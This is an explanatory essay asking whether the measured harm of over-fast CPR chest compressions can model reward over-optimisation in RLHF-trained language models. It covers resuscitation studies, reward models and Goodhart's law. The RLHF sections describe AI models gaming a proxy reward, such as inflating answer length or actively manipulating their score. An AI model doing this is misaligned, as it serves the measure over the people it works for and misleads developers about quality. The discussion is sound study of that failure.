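# Compression Rate in CPR and Reward Over-Optimisation in AI: Whether One Curve Can Serve as a Model for the Other

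## Chest compressions, reward models and the question that links them

Cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) is the emergency treatment for cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping blood. A rescuer repeatedly pushes down on the patient's breastbone, often with rescue breaths in between, to keep some blood moving until the heart beats by itself. Guidelines recommend 100 to 120 compressions a minute, and people often add that going faster leads to more deaths. AI developers have a problem that sounds similar. They train language models to earn a high score from a second model that imitates human judgement, and if this training goes too far, the score can keep rising while the answers get worse.

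In both cases, an increase helps up to a point and does harm beyond it. The medical curve is a possible empirical template for the AI one because researchers have recorded compression rates and survival in thousands of patients. Whether it is a suitable template depends on details of both cases.

### What rescuers control

Even professionals find it hard to tell whether a collapsed person has a pulse, so guidelines tell bystanders to go by simpler signs. *European Resuscitation Council Guidelines 2025 Adult Basic Life Support* (Smyth, van Goor and colleagues, 2025) defines cardiac arrest in practice as being unresponsive and not breathing normally. *Part 7* (2025), the adult basic life support chapter of the American Heart Association's guidelines, estimates that US ambulance services treat about 356,000 adults a year for cardiac arrest outside hospital. In a registry that covers about 56%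 of the US population, 10.5% of such patients in 2024 survived to leave hospital, and about 8.2% did so with good brain function. Because a thousand patients yield only about a hundred survivors, even a real effect of compression rate on survival is hard to detect.

Chest compressions circulate blood when the heart cannot. Each push drives blood towards the brain and other organs, and the chest springs back before the next one. When the rescuer stops, coronary perfusion pressure (the pressure difference that drives blood through the heart's own arteries) falls almost at once. The American Heart Association links that fall to a lower chance of return of spontaneous circulation (ROSC), meaning that the heart beats by itself again, whether or not the patient later survives.

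A rescuer controls four main aspects of chest compressions. Compression rate is the number of compressions per minute, not counting pauses. Compression depth is how far the breastbone moves with each push. Recoil is the chest's return to full height between pushes, and leaning on the chest prevents it. The fourth is the share of the time the rescuer spends compressing, which guidelines express as the compression fraction.

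The rate leaves out pauses, so it can differ from the number of compressions a patient receives each minute. A rescuer who works at 110 a minute but compresses only 60% of the time delivers 66 compressions in a minute, while one who works at 100 a minute for 80% of the time delivers 80.

| Quantity | Target of the American Heart Association | Its grade | Instruction from Smyth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
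| Rate | 100 to 120 a minute | 2a | 100 to 120 a minute |
| Depth | At least 5 cm, avoiding more than 6 cm | 1 | At least 5 cm, not more than 6 cm |
| Recoil | Complete, without leaning | 2a | Complete, without leaning |
| Pauses | Compression fraction of at least 60% | 2b | As few interruptions as possible |

The two guidelines give the same numbers but word their recommendations differently. The American grades run from 1 (strong) through 2a (moderate) to 2b (weak), and the wording follows the grade. Rescuers "should" reach the stated depth, but it is only "reasonable" to compress at 100 to 120 a minute, a recommendation that rests on non-randomised evidence. The European text gives the rate as a direct instruction, which the Resuscitation Council UK's *Adult basic life support guidelines* (2025) repeat.

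Both guidelines draw on reviews by the International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation (ILCOR), a group of resuscitation councils. *BLS 2501 Defining Chest Compression Components* (Smith, Clancy and colleagues, 2025), a review for the committee, kept ILCOR's 2015 advice of 100 to 120 compressions a minute in place until a fuller review is ready. ILCOR calls that advice a strong recommendation on very-low-certainty evidence. A strong recommendation makes sense even with such weak evidence, since rescuers have to compress at some rate and instructors have to teach one. But its strength is a poor guide to how much anyone knows about what happens outside the range.

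The American guidelines also word their limits on depth and rate slightly differently. The depth recommendation includes a warning against exceeding 6 cm, but the rate recommendation only gives a range with an upper limit of 120 per minute, which the association's older guidelines lacked.

An upper bound on compression rate can make sense for two reasons. Survival might level off at around 120 compressions per minute, in which case going faster would tire the rescuer without improving survival. Or survival might peak and then decline. Only the second pattern is an inverted-U dose response, in which the outcome improves as the dose rises to some value and worsens beyond it. To show an inverted U, researchers need evidence on both sides of the peak, and they need to know that the dose itself caused the decline. The cause is hard to isolate in CPR because a rescuer who changes the rate may also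 change the depth. The American Heart Association warns that such interactions confound any attempt to study one component alone.

### How a reward model trains a language model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, much of it from the internet. This gives it a great deal of knowledge but no particular tendency to answer questions helpfully. Developers then train it further, and one of the main methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three-stage RLHF process OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents these stages as the standard pipeline.

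OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. They began by writing good answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next the contractors compared answers that the model had produced, ranking between four and nine at a time. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so the data piled up quickly. On these comparisons the researchers trained a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, *r*. They trained it so that the gap between two answers' scores gives the chance that a contractor would prefer one to the other:

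P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores mean a coin toss, and a lead of two points means an 88% chance of winning.

In the last stage the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The prompts for this stage carry no human labels. The reward model stands in for the contractors, who could never keep up with the number of answers that training consumes. The algorithm does not maximise the bare score, though. For each answer it maximises roughly this:

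r − β × log(probability of the answer under the trained model / probability under the starting model)

The average of the logarithm over the trained model's answers is the KL distance, which measures how far the model's output has moved from where it began. The constant β sets how heavily the algorithm penalises that movement. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model".

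The recipe worked. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Some optimisation pressure, meaning selection or training for a high score, clearly helps, whatever happens when that pressure is high.

The reward score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that developers use in place of their true objective, which is answers that are really good. In OpenAI's own account, the two differ for several reasons. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. They had not written the customers' prompts, so they had to guess what the customers meant. During training they put helpfulness first, but for the final evaluation the researchers asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The reward model adds errors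 of its own because it learns from a limited set of comparisons. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes how developers estimate a proxy from such data and then optimise it "as if it were the objective".

Since 2022, developers have changed the proxy but still rely on one. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes, alongside RLHF, a newer method that rewards a model for answers a program can check, such as solutions to mathematical problems. For qualities that no program can check, developers still need a judge, which is now often another language model. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), for example, several leading models score each answer against a written list of criteria, and a smaller judge model learns to reproduce their median score. That score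 may well be a better measure than a hurried contractor's ranking, but it is still a learned estimate of quality, and the model is still trained to maximise it.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a pattern found in past data is liable to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Neither version explains why this happens. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the reasons into four categories.

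Regressional Goodhart is the mildest type and occurs with every imperfect proxy. Suppose a measure equals the goal plus random noise. Picking the highest scorers then favours lucky noise as well as high true values. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest is rarely the best. If the goal and the noise are independent, bell-shaped and equally spread, someone 10 points above average on the measure is on average 5 points above on the goal, and someone 20 points above is on average 10 points above. The average gain on the goal is half the gain on the measure, but it never becomes a loss.

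That last fact depends on the noise, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. The outcome depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is very large. The paper distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong one, where it harms the goal. The same difference separates survival that levels off from survival that falls.

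In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes into a region where the old relation no longer holds. Someone who wants wind may learn near the ground how wind speed changes with height, then climb past the atmospheric boundary layer, where the relation itself changes. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a second route, in which the relation was only ever an approximation, accurate in the middle of the data and wrong at the edges. Reward models seem very vulnerable to this, because most of OpenAI's comparisons were between answers from models that had only imitated the contractors, and reinforcement learning then moves the language model away from that kind of answer.

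Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises a measure by means that do not advance the goal. A teacher who drills general exam technique can raise a class's marks, but the marks then become a worse sign of what the pupils know. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) explains how the same thing could happen with answer length. Informative answers may tend to be both long and good, so a reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores. Training would then produce longer answers that are no better.

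Adversarial Goodhart needs a second party with aims of its own. According to a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people started breeding cobras to collect it. For a reward model, the second party would be the language model being trained, if it actively manipulated its score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left this case out because the models of 2022 were too weak for such strategies, and it cautioned that its results might not apply to models capable of them.

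### What a template could offer

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) informally states the usual expectation that optimising the proxy improves the true objective at first, then worsens it once the correlation between them breaks down. A plot of the true objective against optimisation pressure would be an inverted U, and experimenters have since measured such curves. The question is whether the measured harm from compressing the chest too fast can serve as an empirical template for reward over-optimisation, the range in which further increases in the proxy score lower the true objective.

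A "template" can be as modest as an illustration. CPR might be a familiar case that helps people grasp how more of a good thing can turn harmful. For this, the two curves only need a similar shape, though an illustration presented as empirical also has to be true.

A shared mechanism would be much more useful. If compressions above some rate fail for a reason that also operates in AI training, AI developers could use what doctors know about it to decide what to watch for and which remedies to try. A similar shape does not establish a shared mechanism, because very different processes can produce a curve with one hump.

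The most ambitious reading is that numbers from the medical data could predict where quality peaks during a training run, or how steeply it falls afterwards. This would require a rule for converting compressions per minute into KL distance, and a reason to believe that rule.

How far up this scale CPR can go depends partly on how well established the medical curve is. If the decline above 120 compressions a minute is uncertain, or if something other than the rate causes it, the curve is less useful as a model. It also depends on whether the two curves plot the same kind of thing. Compression rate is a setting that a rescuer chooses, perhaps with a metronome, and nobody takes a higher rate as proof that the patient is doing better. A reward is a score that developers do read as a sign of success, and training searches for answers that raise it.

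## How compression rate changes blood flow

Each cycle of push and release lasts 600 milliseconds at 100 compressions a minute, 500 at 120, and 429 at 140. The push sends blood out of the chest and the release lets it back in, so a faster rate gives more pushes but less time for blood to leave and return during each cycle. Whether a faster rate helps the patient depends on how much less effective each compression becomes.

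*Developing a kinematic understanding of chest compressions* (Lampe, Tai and colleagues, 2015) describes two accounts of how compressions move blood. In the older account, the breastbone squeezes the heart against the spine. In the newer one, the push drives blood out by raising the pressure in the whole chest, while valves in the veins beyond the chest stop it from flowing backwards. Even when a rescuer follows the guidelines, manual compressions give the brain only 30 to 40% of its normal blood flow and the heart less than a third, according to *Addition of Audiovisual Feedback During Standard Compressions Is Associated with Improved Ability* (Aguilar, Asakawa and colleagues, 2018).

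When the rescuer lets go, the pressure in the chest drops and blood from the veins refills the heart. The amount that returns limits how much the next push can eject. The heart muscle also gets most of its own blood during the release. This blood flows through the coronary arteries, which branch off the aorta, the body's main artery. Most of it drains into the right atrium, the chamber that receives blood from the veins. A push raises the pressure in both the aorta and the right atrium, so there is little difference to drive blood through the heart muscle. Between pushes, the pressure in the aorta stays above that in the atrium, and this difference is called the coronary perfusion pressure.

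### A model of refilling

The blood that a rescuer moves each minute is the product of two numbers:

flow = compression rate × volume per compression

A higher compression rate shortens the release between compressions, which leaves less time for refilling, so each compression moves less blood. If the volume per compression stayed the same, 140 compressions a minute would deliver 40% more blood than 100. Blood flow falls only if that volume shrinks proportionally faster than the rate grows.

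A toy model shows when that happens. It is purely an illustration, and nobody has fitted its numbers to patients. Suppose the heart fills quickly at first and then ever more slowly, so that after a release of *t* seconds the next push ejects

volume = 1 − exp(−t / τ)

Here 1 is the volume a full heart would eject, and τ describes how slowly the heart fills. With τ at 0.2 seconds, the heart is 63% full after a release of 0.2 seconds and 86% full after 0.4.

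The result depends on which part of the cycle a faster rescuer shortens. Some rescuers might speed up the push and the release equally, so that the release always takes half the cycle. Others might need 0.2 seconds for every push, so they can only go faster by shortening the release.

| Rate per minute | Release, equal halves | Flow, equal halves | Release, fixed push | Flow, fixed push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
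| 100 | 300 ms | 78 | 400 ms | 86 |
| 120 | 250 ms | 86 | 300 ms | 93 |
| 140 | 214 ms | 92 | 229 ms | 95 |
| 160 | 188 ms | 97 | 175 ms | 93 |

When the push and the release each take half the cycle, flow keeps rising slowly with the compression rate, towards a ceiling of 150 units. When the push lasts a fixed time, flow peaks near 140 compressions a minute and then declines gently, and at 180 a minute it is still slightly higher than at 100. So having less time for refilling does not by itself mean that faster compressions move less blood.

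The position of the peak also depends heavily on how fast the heart fills. The fixed-push peak falls to about 110 a minute if the heart fills half as fast, and rises to about 170 if it fills twice as fast. To derive a limit of 120 from refilling alone, one would need to know how fast the heart fills in a real patient in cardiac arrest and how real rescuers divide their cycles.

More serious work also suggests that the best rate varies. Bruckner, Neset and colleagues (2022), in *Chest Compression Rates of 90/min versus 180/min during Neonatal Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, describe a mathematical model by Babbs and colleagues in which the best rate depends on body size and reaches 184 a minute for a 3 kg newborn. They also cite an experiment on dogs weighing 6 to 16 kg, in which rates ranged from 20 to 140 a minute and the heart's output peaked at an estimated 126. If smaller bodies do best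 at faster rates, the best rate for an adult human should be somewhat below 126, which would fit the guideline, but this is an extrapolation from small dogs.

Bruckner and colleagues experimented on 14 newborn piglets weighing about 2 kg. A machine compressed their chests 90 or 180 times a minute, always to a third of the chest's depth. At 180, the piglets had higher blood pressure between compressions and more flow in the carotid artery, which supplies the brain. All seven piglets in that group regained a heartbeat, compared with five of seven at 90, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their hearts evidently had enough time to fill even at 180, a rate far above those in the adult guidelines.

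### Blood for the heart muscle

A heart needs its own blood supply to restart, so coronary flow may matter more than total flow. Aguilar and colleagues set out the argument for an upper limit on compression rate on this basis. In animals, coronary flow rises with the pressure in the aorta between compressions, and so with the compression rate. Above 120 compressions a minute, the relationship weakens because less time is available for coronary flow.

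In the toy model's rough estimates, if compression and release take equal time, the releases add up to 30 seconds in every minute of compressions at any rate, so going faster doesn't reduce the time for coronary flow. If each push lasts a fixed time, the releases add up to 36 seconds at 120 compressions a minute and 32 seconds at 140. Speeding up from 120 to 140 then raises total flow by about 2% but cuts the time for coronary flow by 11%. Unless the perfusion pressure rises to compensate, the heart muscle gets less blood while the body as a whole gets slightly more.

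*A Randomized Controlled Trial of Compression Rates during Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (Hwang, Cha and colleagues, 2016) reviews earlier studies, which suggest that higher pressure partly compensates for the shorter time available for coronary flow. In one study, that time fell linearly as the rate rose, but the heart's output and the aortic pressure between compressions both increased. In an animal experiment, 150 compressions a minute produced a higher output than 100, but flow to the heart muscle and the brain was no different. For the organs that matter most, the effect of a faster rate was therefore a plateau rather than an inverted U.

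One animal study comes closer to showing harm. *Pilot Study to Compare the Use of End‐Tidal Carbon Dioxide–Guided and Diastolic Blood Pressure–Guided Chest Compression Delivery* used ten pigs, one to two weeks old. Every two minutes, the researchers switched between guiding compressions to achieve high end-tidal CO2 and guiding them to achieve high diastolic pressure. End-tidal CO2 is the carbon dioxide at the end of a breath out, which doctors use as an indirect sign of blood flow. Diastolic pressure is the blood pressure between compressions.

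Aiming for CO2 led to 149 compressions a minute, compared with 120 when the target was diastolic pressure. It raised CO2 from 22.5 to 26.4 millimetres of mercury (mmHg), but the pressure driving blood through the heart muscle was only 2.4 mmHg, compared with 6.0 with the diastolic target. The pressure driving blood through the brain was also lower. This is a small case of Goodhart's law within CPR, with CO2 as the proxy. It is weaker evidence against fast compressions themselves, because the guidance could have changed more about the compressions than their rate.

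Two experiments on pigs held the rate at 100 a minute and changed the timing within each cycle. In Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020), *Duty cycle of 33% increases cardiac output during cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, a robot spent either a third or half of each cycle on compression, always to a depth of 5 cm. These settings happen to match the top row of the toy model, with releases of 400 and 300 milliseconds. The longer release raised coronary perfusion pressure by 4.7 mmHg and end-tidal CO2 by 1 mmHg. The experiment used only six pigs, and perfusion pressure was missing for two of them under one setting and three under the other. Kim and colleagues also cite an earlier pig experiment, at 80 a minute, in which shortening the compression made no difference to coronary perfusion pressure.

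Lampe and colleagues varied how quickly the chest came back up. Their machine always allowed 300 milliseconds between the end of one push and the start of the next, but the breastbone took 100, 200 or 300 milliseconds to rise. At the slowest setting, it reached full height just as the next push began. With compressions 4.8 cm deep, carotid flow was then about 20% lower than at the other settings, and coronary perfusion pressure was 7.9 mmHg, compared with 10.3 mmHg for a 200-millisecond rise. They suggest that the missing pause at full height may explain the difference. A faster rescuer has less time for such a pause, so a high rate might reduce flow in the same way, but this is an inference because the machine's rate never changed.

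There is little evidence from adults. Hwang and colleagues mention a small human study in which coronary perfusion pressure was higher at 120 compressions a minute than at 60, which is a good reason to go faster than 60. The idea that coronary flow in adults drops above 120 comes from animal work and from reasoning about time.

### Shallow pushes, leaning and fatigue

The calculations so far assume that rescuers push just as deep when they go faster, but often they do not. In *Excessive chest compression rate is associated with insufficient compression depth*, Monsieurs, De Regge and colleagues (2012) recorded 213,409 compressions by health professionals on 133 patients outside hospital. More than a third of the compressions were faster than 120 a minute. In their statistical model, compressions were deepest, at 4.5 cm, at a rate of 86 a minute. Depth fell steadily at faster rates and dropped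 below 4 cm above 145 a minute. On average, compressions were 4.5 cm deep at rates of 80 to 120 a minute and 4.1 cm at faster rates.

A loss of 0.4 cm is modest. Before looking at the data, the researchers had decided to count only differences above 0.5 cm as clinically significant, and 40 of the 133 patients had one that large. In the toy model, if the volume per compression is proportional to depth, a 9% shallower push cuts flow at 140 a minute to 84 units with equal halves and 87 with a fixed push, compared with 86 and 93 at 120 a minute. A realistic loss of depth can therefore produce a peak even where refilling alone gives a curve that never declines. The proportionality is an assumption, and 4.1 cm is an average over all rates above 120 a minute.

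The loss of depth is partly mechanical. *Effect of cardiopulmonary resuscitation compression rate on end-tidal carbon dioxide concentration* (Gonzalez, Levine and colleagues, 1988) reports that a compression machine tested on a manikin needed more force to reach the same depth at higher rates, because each push lasted less time. A person who speeds up without pushing harder will probably give shallower compressions.

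How much this loss of depth matters depends on how deep the rescuer was already pushing. Lee, Min and colleagues (2023), in *Cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, studied 50 patients in two South Korean emergency departments, where the average depth was 6.5 cm. Depth fell as rate rose, but the correlation was weak (−0.295), with rate accounting for about 9% of the variation in depth. Across 441 one-minute stretches of recording, average depth was below 5 cm in 12.5% of those above 120 compressions a minute, compared with 2.3% of those at 100 to 120. Yet the fast stretches were also more often within the recommended 5 to 6 cm (43% against 32%), because the staff usually pushed too deep and could often lose some depth without becoming too shallow.

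Incomplete recoil may also cause harm. A rescuer who leans on the chest keeps the pressure inside it high, which hinders venous return. Lampe and colleagues note that leaning is common in real resuscitations, but that the evidence of harm comes mainly from animals. Rescuers probably lean more when they hurry. *Comparison of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Quality in a Simulated Model* links a poor compression rate to inadequate recoil and filling, though its researchers actually measured faster and shallower compressions during ambulance transport. Lee and colleagues could not check the link in their patients because their defibrillators did not record incomplete release.

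Fatigue could make all of this worse over time. In manikin studies cited by Bruckner and colleagues, which compared 90 with 120 compressions a minute, rescuers tired more at the higher rate, and depth fell by up to half within about two minutes. Paramedics seem to tire much less. In *Decay in chest compression quality due to fatigue is rare* (Bjørshol, Sunde and colleagues, 2011), one member of each of 19 paramedic teams did all the compressions on a manikin for 12 minutes, and quality declined in only a few of them. Both results come from manikins, and Aguilar and colleagues point out that a human chest gets stiffer the further it is pushed down, while a manikin's does not. Hwang and colleagues' hospital teams changed over every two minutes anyway. Fatigue is therefore a plausible cause of decline for a lone bystander, but a doubtful one for a well-staffed team.

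### Carbon dioxide and blood pressure in patients

*The Relationship Between Chest Compression Rates and Outcomes from Cardiac Arrest* (Idris, Guffey and colleagues, 2012) reports that earlier animal and human studies found the greatest blood flow near 120 compressions a minute. Most of the evidence in humans comes from end-tidal CO2 readings. Blood carries carbon dioxide from the body to the lungs, where it is exhaled, so the reading is low when compressions move little blood. *Physiology-Guided Resuscitation*, a review, cites studies in which higher readings accompanied higher cardiac output and coronary perfusion pressure.

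The CO2 reading is still a rough guide. Breathing affects it strongly. Murphy, Bobrow and colleagues (2016) found in *Association between Prehospital CPR Quality and End-Tidal Carbon Dioxide Levels* that ten extra breaths a minute was associated with a 17% lower reading, while an extra centimetre of compression depth was associated with a reading only 4% higher. And because CO2 reflects blood flow through the lungs, it can rise while the blood supply to the heart muscle gets worse, as it did in the young pigs.

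The clearest human evidence for 120 compressions a minute comes from *A study of chest compression rates during cardiopulmonary resuscitation in humans* (Kern and colleagues, 1992). Rescuers followed an audible tone at 80 or 120 a minute and then switched to the other rate, so the study compared both rates in each of the 23 patients. Average CO2 was 13.0 mmHg at 80 and 15.0 at 120, and 19 patients had a higher reading at 120. Introducing the tone made a bigger difference, raising readings from 8.7 mmHg, when rescuers kept their own time, to 14.0 after a minute.

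Hwang and colleagues randomly assigned patients to 100 or 120 compressions a minute and used a display to guide the rescuers' compression depth. Depth was almost identical in the two groups, so this is a fairly clean test of rate. Average CO2 was 25 mmHg at 100 compressions a minute and 27 mmHg at 120, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Larger observational studies also find that rate matters little. *Quantitative relationship between end-tidal carbon dioxide and CPR quality* (Sheak et al., 2015) analysed 583 cardiac arrests in 15-second segments. Each extra centimetre of depth was associated with 1.4 mmHg more CO2, but rate did not predict CO2. *Contribution of chest compressions to end-tidal carbon dioxide levels* (2022) compared 394 pairs of nearby stretches of CPR, each pair from the same patient, to remove differences between patients. On a common scale, the coefficient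 was 0.95 for changes in depth and 0.04 for changes in rate.

Murphy and colleagues' results may help explain why rate looks so unimportant. In their 230 patients, ten more compressions a minute were associated with 0.5% more CO2, which was not statistically significant. After they adjusted for depth, breathing and the speed of release, the figure rose to 1.7%, which was significant but still tiny. This would fit if faster compressions help slightly in themselves but tend to be worse in other ways, such as being shallower.

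A Belgian study by De Roos and colleagues (2022), included in ILCOR's data tables, suggests the opposite for some patients. Among 36 people whose heart rhythm a defibrillator could not treat, ten more compressions a minute was associated with 2.1 mmHg less CO2. There was no clear effect among the other 11 patients or in the whole group of 47. One small subgroup is not enough to establish that CO2 declines as compressions get faster.

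A straight line fitted across many rates can come out flat even if CO2 rises up to 120 compressions a minute and falls afterwards. Murphy and colleagues plotted their readings and saw a roughly straight relationship, and curved models gave the same result in the 2022 study. But the typical rate was about 101 a minute in Murphy's patients, and half the rates in the 2022 study were between 106 and 116, so these data contain little information about the effect of 140 a minute.

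The best human experiment on compression rate is still the one by Gonzalez and colleagues, which ILCOR lists under another of its authors, Ornato. They attached a computer-controlled compression machine to 18 patients and raised the rate from 60 to 140 a minute in steps of 20. The machine kept its force constant and compressed the chest for half of each cycle. Under these conditions, the toy model predicts that flow will rise by about two thirds, but end-tidal CO2 did not change significantly, and systolic pressure, the peak during each push, fell from 59 to 46 mmHg.

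The constant force makes it harder to attribute this apparent harm to the faster rate. On a manikin, the machine needed more force at higher rates to reach the same depth, so it probably compressed the patients less deeply as it sped up. Shallower compressions could explain both the lower systolic pressure and the lack of a rise in CO2.

Diastolic pressure stayed at about 23 mmHg at every rate. ILCOR's tables show the same pattern in 164 children in hospital, whose systolic pressure was 4 mmHg lower at 121 to 140 compressions a minute than at 100 to 120, while their diastolic pressure was practically the same. The coronary argument predicts a drop in diastolic pressure, the pressure between compressions, but the measured drop was in systolic pressure. Coronary flow could still have fallen, because it also depends on the pressure in the right atrium and on the time available for flow.

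## What observational studies found about rate and survival

Blood flow matters only because patients' lives depend on it, so this section looks for an inverted U in records of real resuscitations. Smith and colleagues searched the medical literature up to 5 August 2025, screened 16,901 titles and abstracts, and kept 39 studies of compression rate, depth or recoil, 29 in adults and 10 in children. The newest studies date from 2024. Among the studies of survival, only the trial by Hwang and colleagues randomised the rate.

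The other survival studies are observational. A defibrillator or a sensor on the chest records how fast rescuers pressed, and researchers later compare the outcomes of patients who received compressions at different rates. Most report an adjusted odds ratio. If 20 of 100 patients survive, the odds of survival are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in a reference group, and researchers adjust it to try to account for other measured differences, such as age or whether anyone saw the collapse. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The 95% confidence interval gives the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well, if chance is the only source of error.

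### Restarting the heart

Idris and colleagues analysed 3,098 adults treated by ambulance crews in the US and Canada between December 2005 and May 2007. The recommended rate was then "about 100" a minute, according to NEJM's summary of the study. Compression rates in the first five minutes of CPR averaged 112, with a standard deviation of 19, so many patients received compressions faster than today's limit.

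The researchers fitted a cubic spline, a flexible curve that follows bends in the data. The chance of ROSC rose with the compression rate up to about 125 a minute and then declined. The curve as a whole was statistically significant (p = 0.012), but this result doesn't test the decline separately. A cruder analysis, listed in ILCOR's tables, shows no decline: the odds of ROSC above 140 a minute were 1.01 times those at 80 to 140, with an interval of 0.72 to 1.41. Both results can be true because the 80 to 140 band includes slow rates as well as the peak, but the decline can't be very steep.

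Idris and colleagues found no significant association between rate and survival to hospital discharge, whether they grouped rates into bands or fitted a curve. The odds ratio above 140 a minute was 0.61, with an interval of 0.29 to 1.25. For a patient with the study's average 8.6% chance of survival, 0.61 would mean a chance of 5.4%, but anything from 2.7% to 10.5% fits the data. The study therefore doesn't show that very fast compressions reduce survival, but it is only weak evidence that they don't. If the rates followed a bell curve, only about 220 patients were above 140, and about 19 of them would have lived at the average survival rate, too few to show whether such fast compressions affect survival.

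The study in which outcomes peaked at the highest compression rate took place in a hospital. Kilgannon, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2017), in *Association between chest compression rates and clinical outcomes following in-hospital cardiac arrest*, followed 222 consecutive adults at one academic medical centre, where staff compressed at an average of 139 a minute. ROSC occurred in 29% of patients at 100 to 120 a minute, 64% at 121 to 140, and 49% above 140. After adjustment for compression fraction and other known predictors, the odds ratio for ROSC at 121 to 140 compared with 100 to 120 was 4.48, with an interval of 1.42 to 14.14.

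Patients in the faster group were 2.2 times as likely to regain a heartbeat (64% against 29%), not four and a half times as likely. The odds ratio is larger because odds grow faster than percentages when an outcome is common. The interval is also very wide. Starting from a 29% chance of ROSC, a ratio of 1.42 would raise it to 37%, and a ratio of 14.14 to 85%. Because the whole interval lies above 1, chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the difference, but the size of the difference remains very uncertain. The interval also does not account for bias. If staff compressed more slowly on patients who were already harder to save, the whole interval would be too high, however narrow it was.

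The interval is probably wide mostly because the reference group was small. If compression rates followed a bell curve with an average of 139 a minute and a standard deviation of 15, only about 23 patients would have received 120 a minute or fewer, and about seven of them would have regained a heartbeat. Different outcomes in a few of these patients could have changed the result a great deal.

The drop from 64% to 49% above 140 a minute is based on larger groups, probably about a hundred patients each. It is the closest this study comes to showing harm from speed, although the drop occurs well above the guideline's limit. In finer bands, the odds ratio was highest at 121 to 130 a minute (5.17) and fell to 4.21, 2.03 and 1.78 in successively faster bands. This is surprisingly close to the peak near 125 that Idris and colleagues found outside hospital. But the intervals overlap heavily, and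 even the fastest band, above 150, had a higher estimate than the recommended range.

In a hospital study by Abella and colleagues (2005), which ILCOR lists, the average compression rate was 90 a minute in patients who regained a heartbeat and 79 in those who did not. An older American Heart Association statement reports that ROSC after in-hospital arrest falls from 72% to 42% when rescuers compress too slowly. It therefore seems plausible that ROSC becomes more likely as the rate rises from well below 100 a minute to at least 100.

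### Survival with good brain function

Restarting the heart is of limited value if the patient dies the next day or never wakes up. The largest study with a better outcome measure is *Predictors of neurological outcome after out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, by Awad, Humphries and colleagues (2022). They analysed 22,416 adults whom ambulance crews treated between 2011 and 2015, and counted those who survived with good neurological function. Compared with 50 to 99 compressions a minute, the odds ratio for this outcome was 1.59 (1.31 to 1.95) at 100 to 120 and 0.97 (0.65 to 1.44) above 120. Patients did best in the recommended range of 100 to 120, and those above it did no better than those below it.

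The outcome that patients care about follows an inverted U as the compression rate rises. The published figures do not directly compare rates above 120 with rates of 100 to 120, but dividing 0.97 by 1.59 gives an odds ratio of about 0.61 for going above 120. A rough calculation from the two intervals gives a plausible range of about 0.4 to 0.9, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. This study supports the guideline's upper limit better than any other in this section.

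The drop may have other explanations, though. Awad and colleagues studied differences between men and women, and compression rate was one of several variables in their model. The same model gives an odds ratio of 0.10 for adrenaline and 5.03 for therapeutic cooling. These are unlikely to be the effects of the treatments, because patients who recover within minutes never need adrenaline, and doctors generally cool only patients whose hearts have restarted. An odds ratio from this model can therefore reflect both how a resuscitation was going and the effect of the rescuers' actions. The model also groups all rates above 120 together, so it cannot show whether the drop begins at 121 or at 150.

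In *Optimal Combination of Compression Rate and Depth During Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, Duval, Pepe and colleagues (2019) looked for the combination of rate and depth associated with the best survival with good function. They studied 3,643 patients who had cardiac arrests outside hospital between 2007 and 2009, with recorded rates of 60 to 160 compressions a minute and depths of 2 to 6 cm in the first five minutes of CPR. The best combination was 107 compressions a minute at a depth of 4.7 cm. Among patients whose compressions were within 20% of both values, 6.0% survived with good function, compared with 4.3% of the others (odds ratio 1.44, confidence interval 1.07 to 1.94, p = 0.02).

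That p-value is probably too low. According to ILCOR's tables, the comparison used the same 3,643 patients, and the tables mention no separate group for checking the result. The highest point on a noisy surface is partly high by luck, so patients near it will tend to look better off even if rate and depth make no difference. This is an example of regressional Goodhart. If researchers tried ten separate target zones and none of them mattered, each would have about a 1% chance of producing a favourable result this strong, but the best of the ten would have a chance of nearly 10%. Duval and colleagues fitted a smooth surface instead of trying ten zones, so this figure is only an illustration, but a new set of patients would provide a much better test.

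Even if the optimum were confirmed, it would provide little evidence for or against the limit of 120. The favourable zone runs from 86 to 128 compressions a minute, so it includes rates below and above the guideline's range. A patient could also fall outside the zone because of depth alone. The best depth, 4.7 cm, is slightly below the guideline's minimum.

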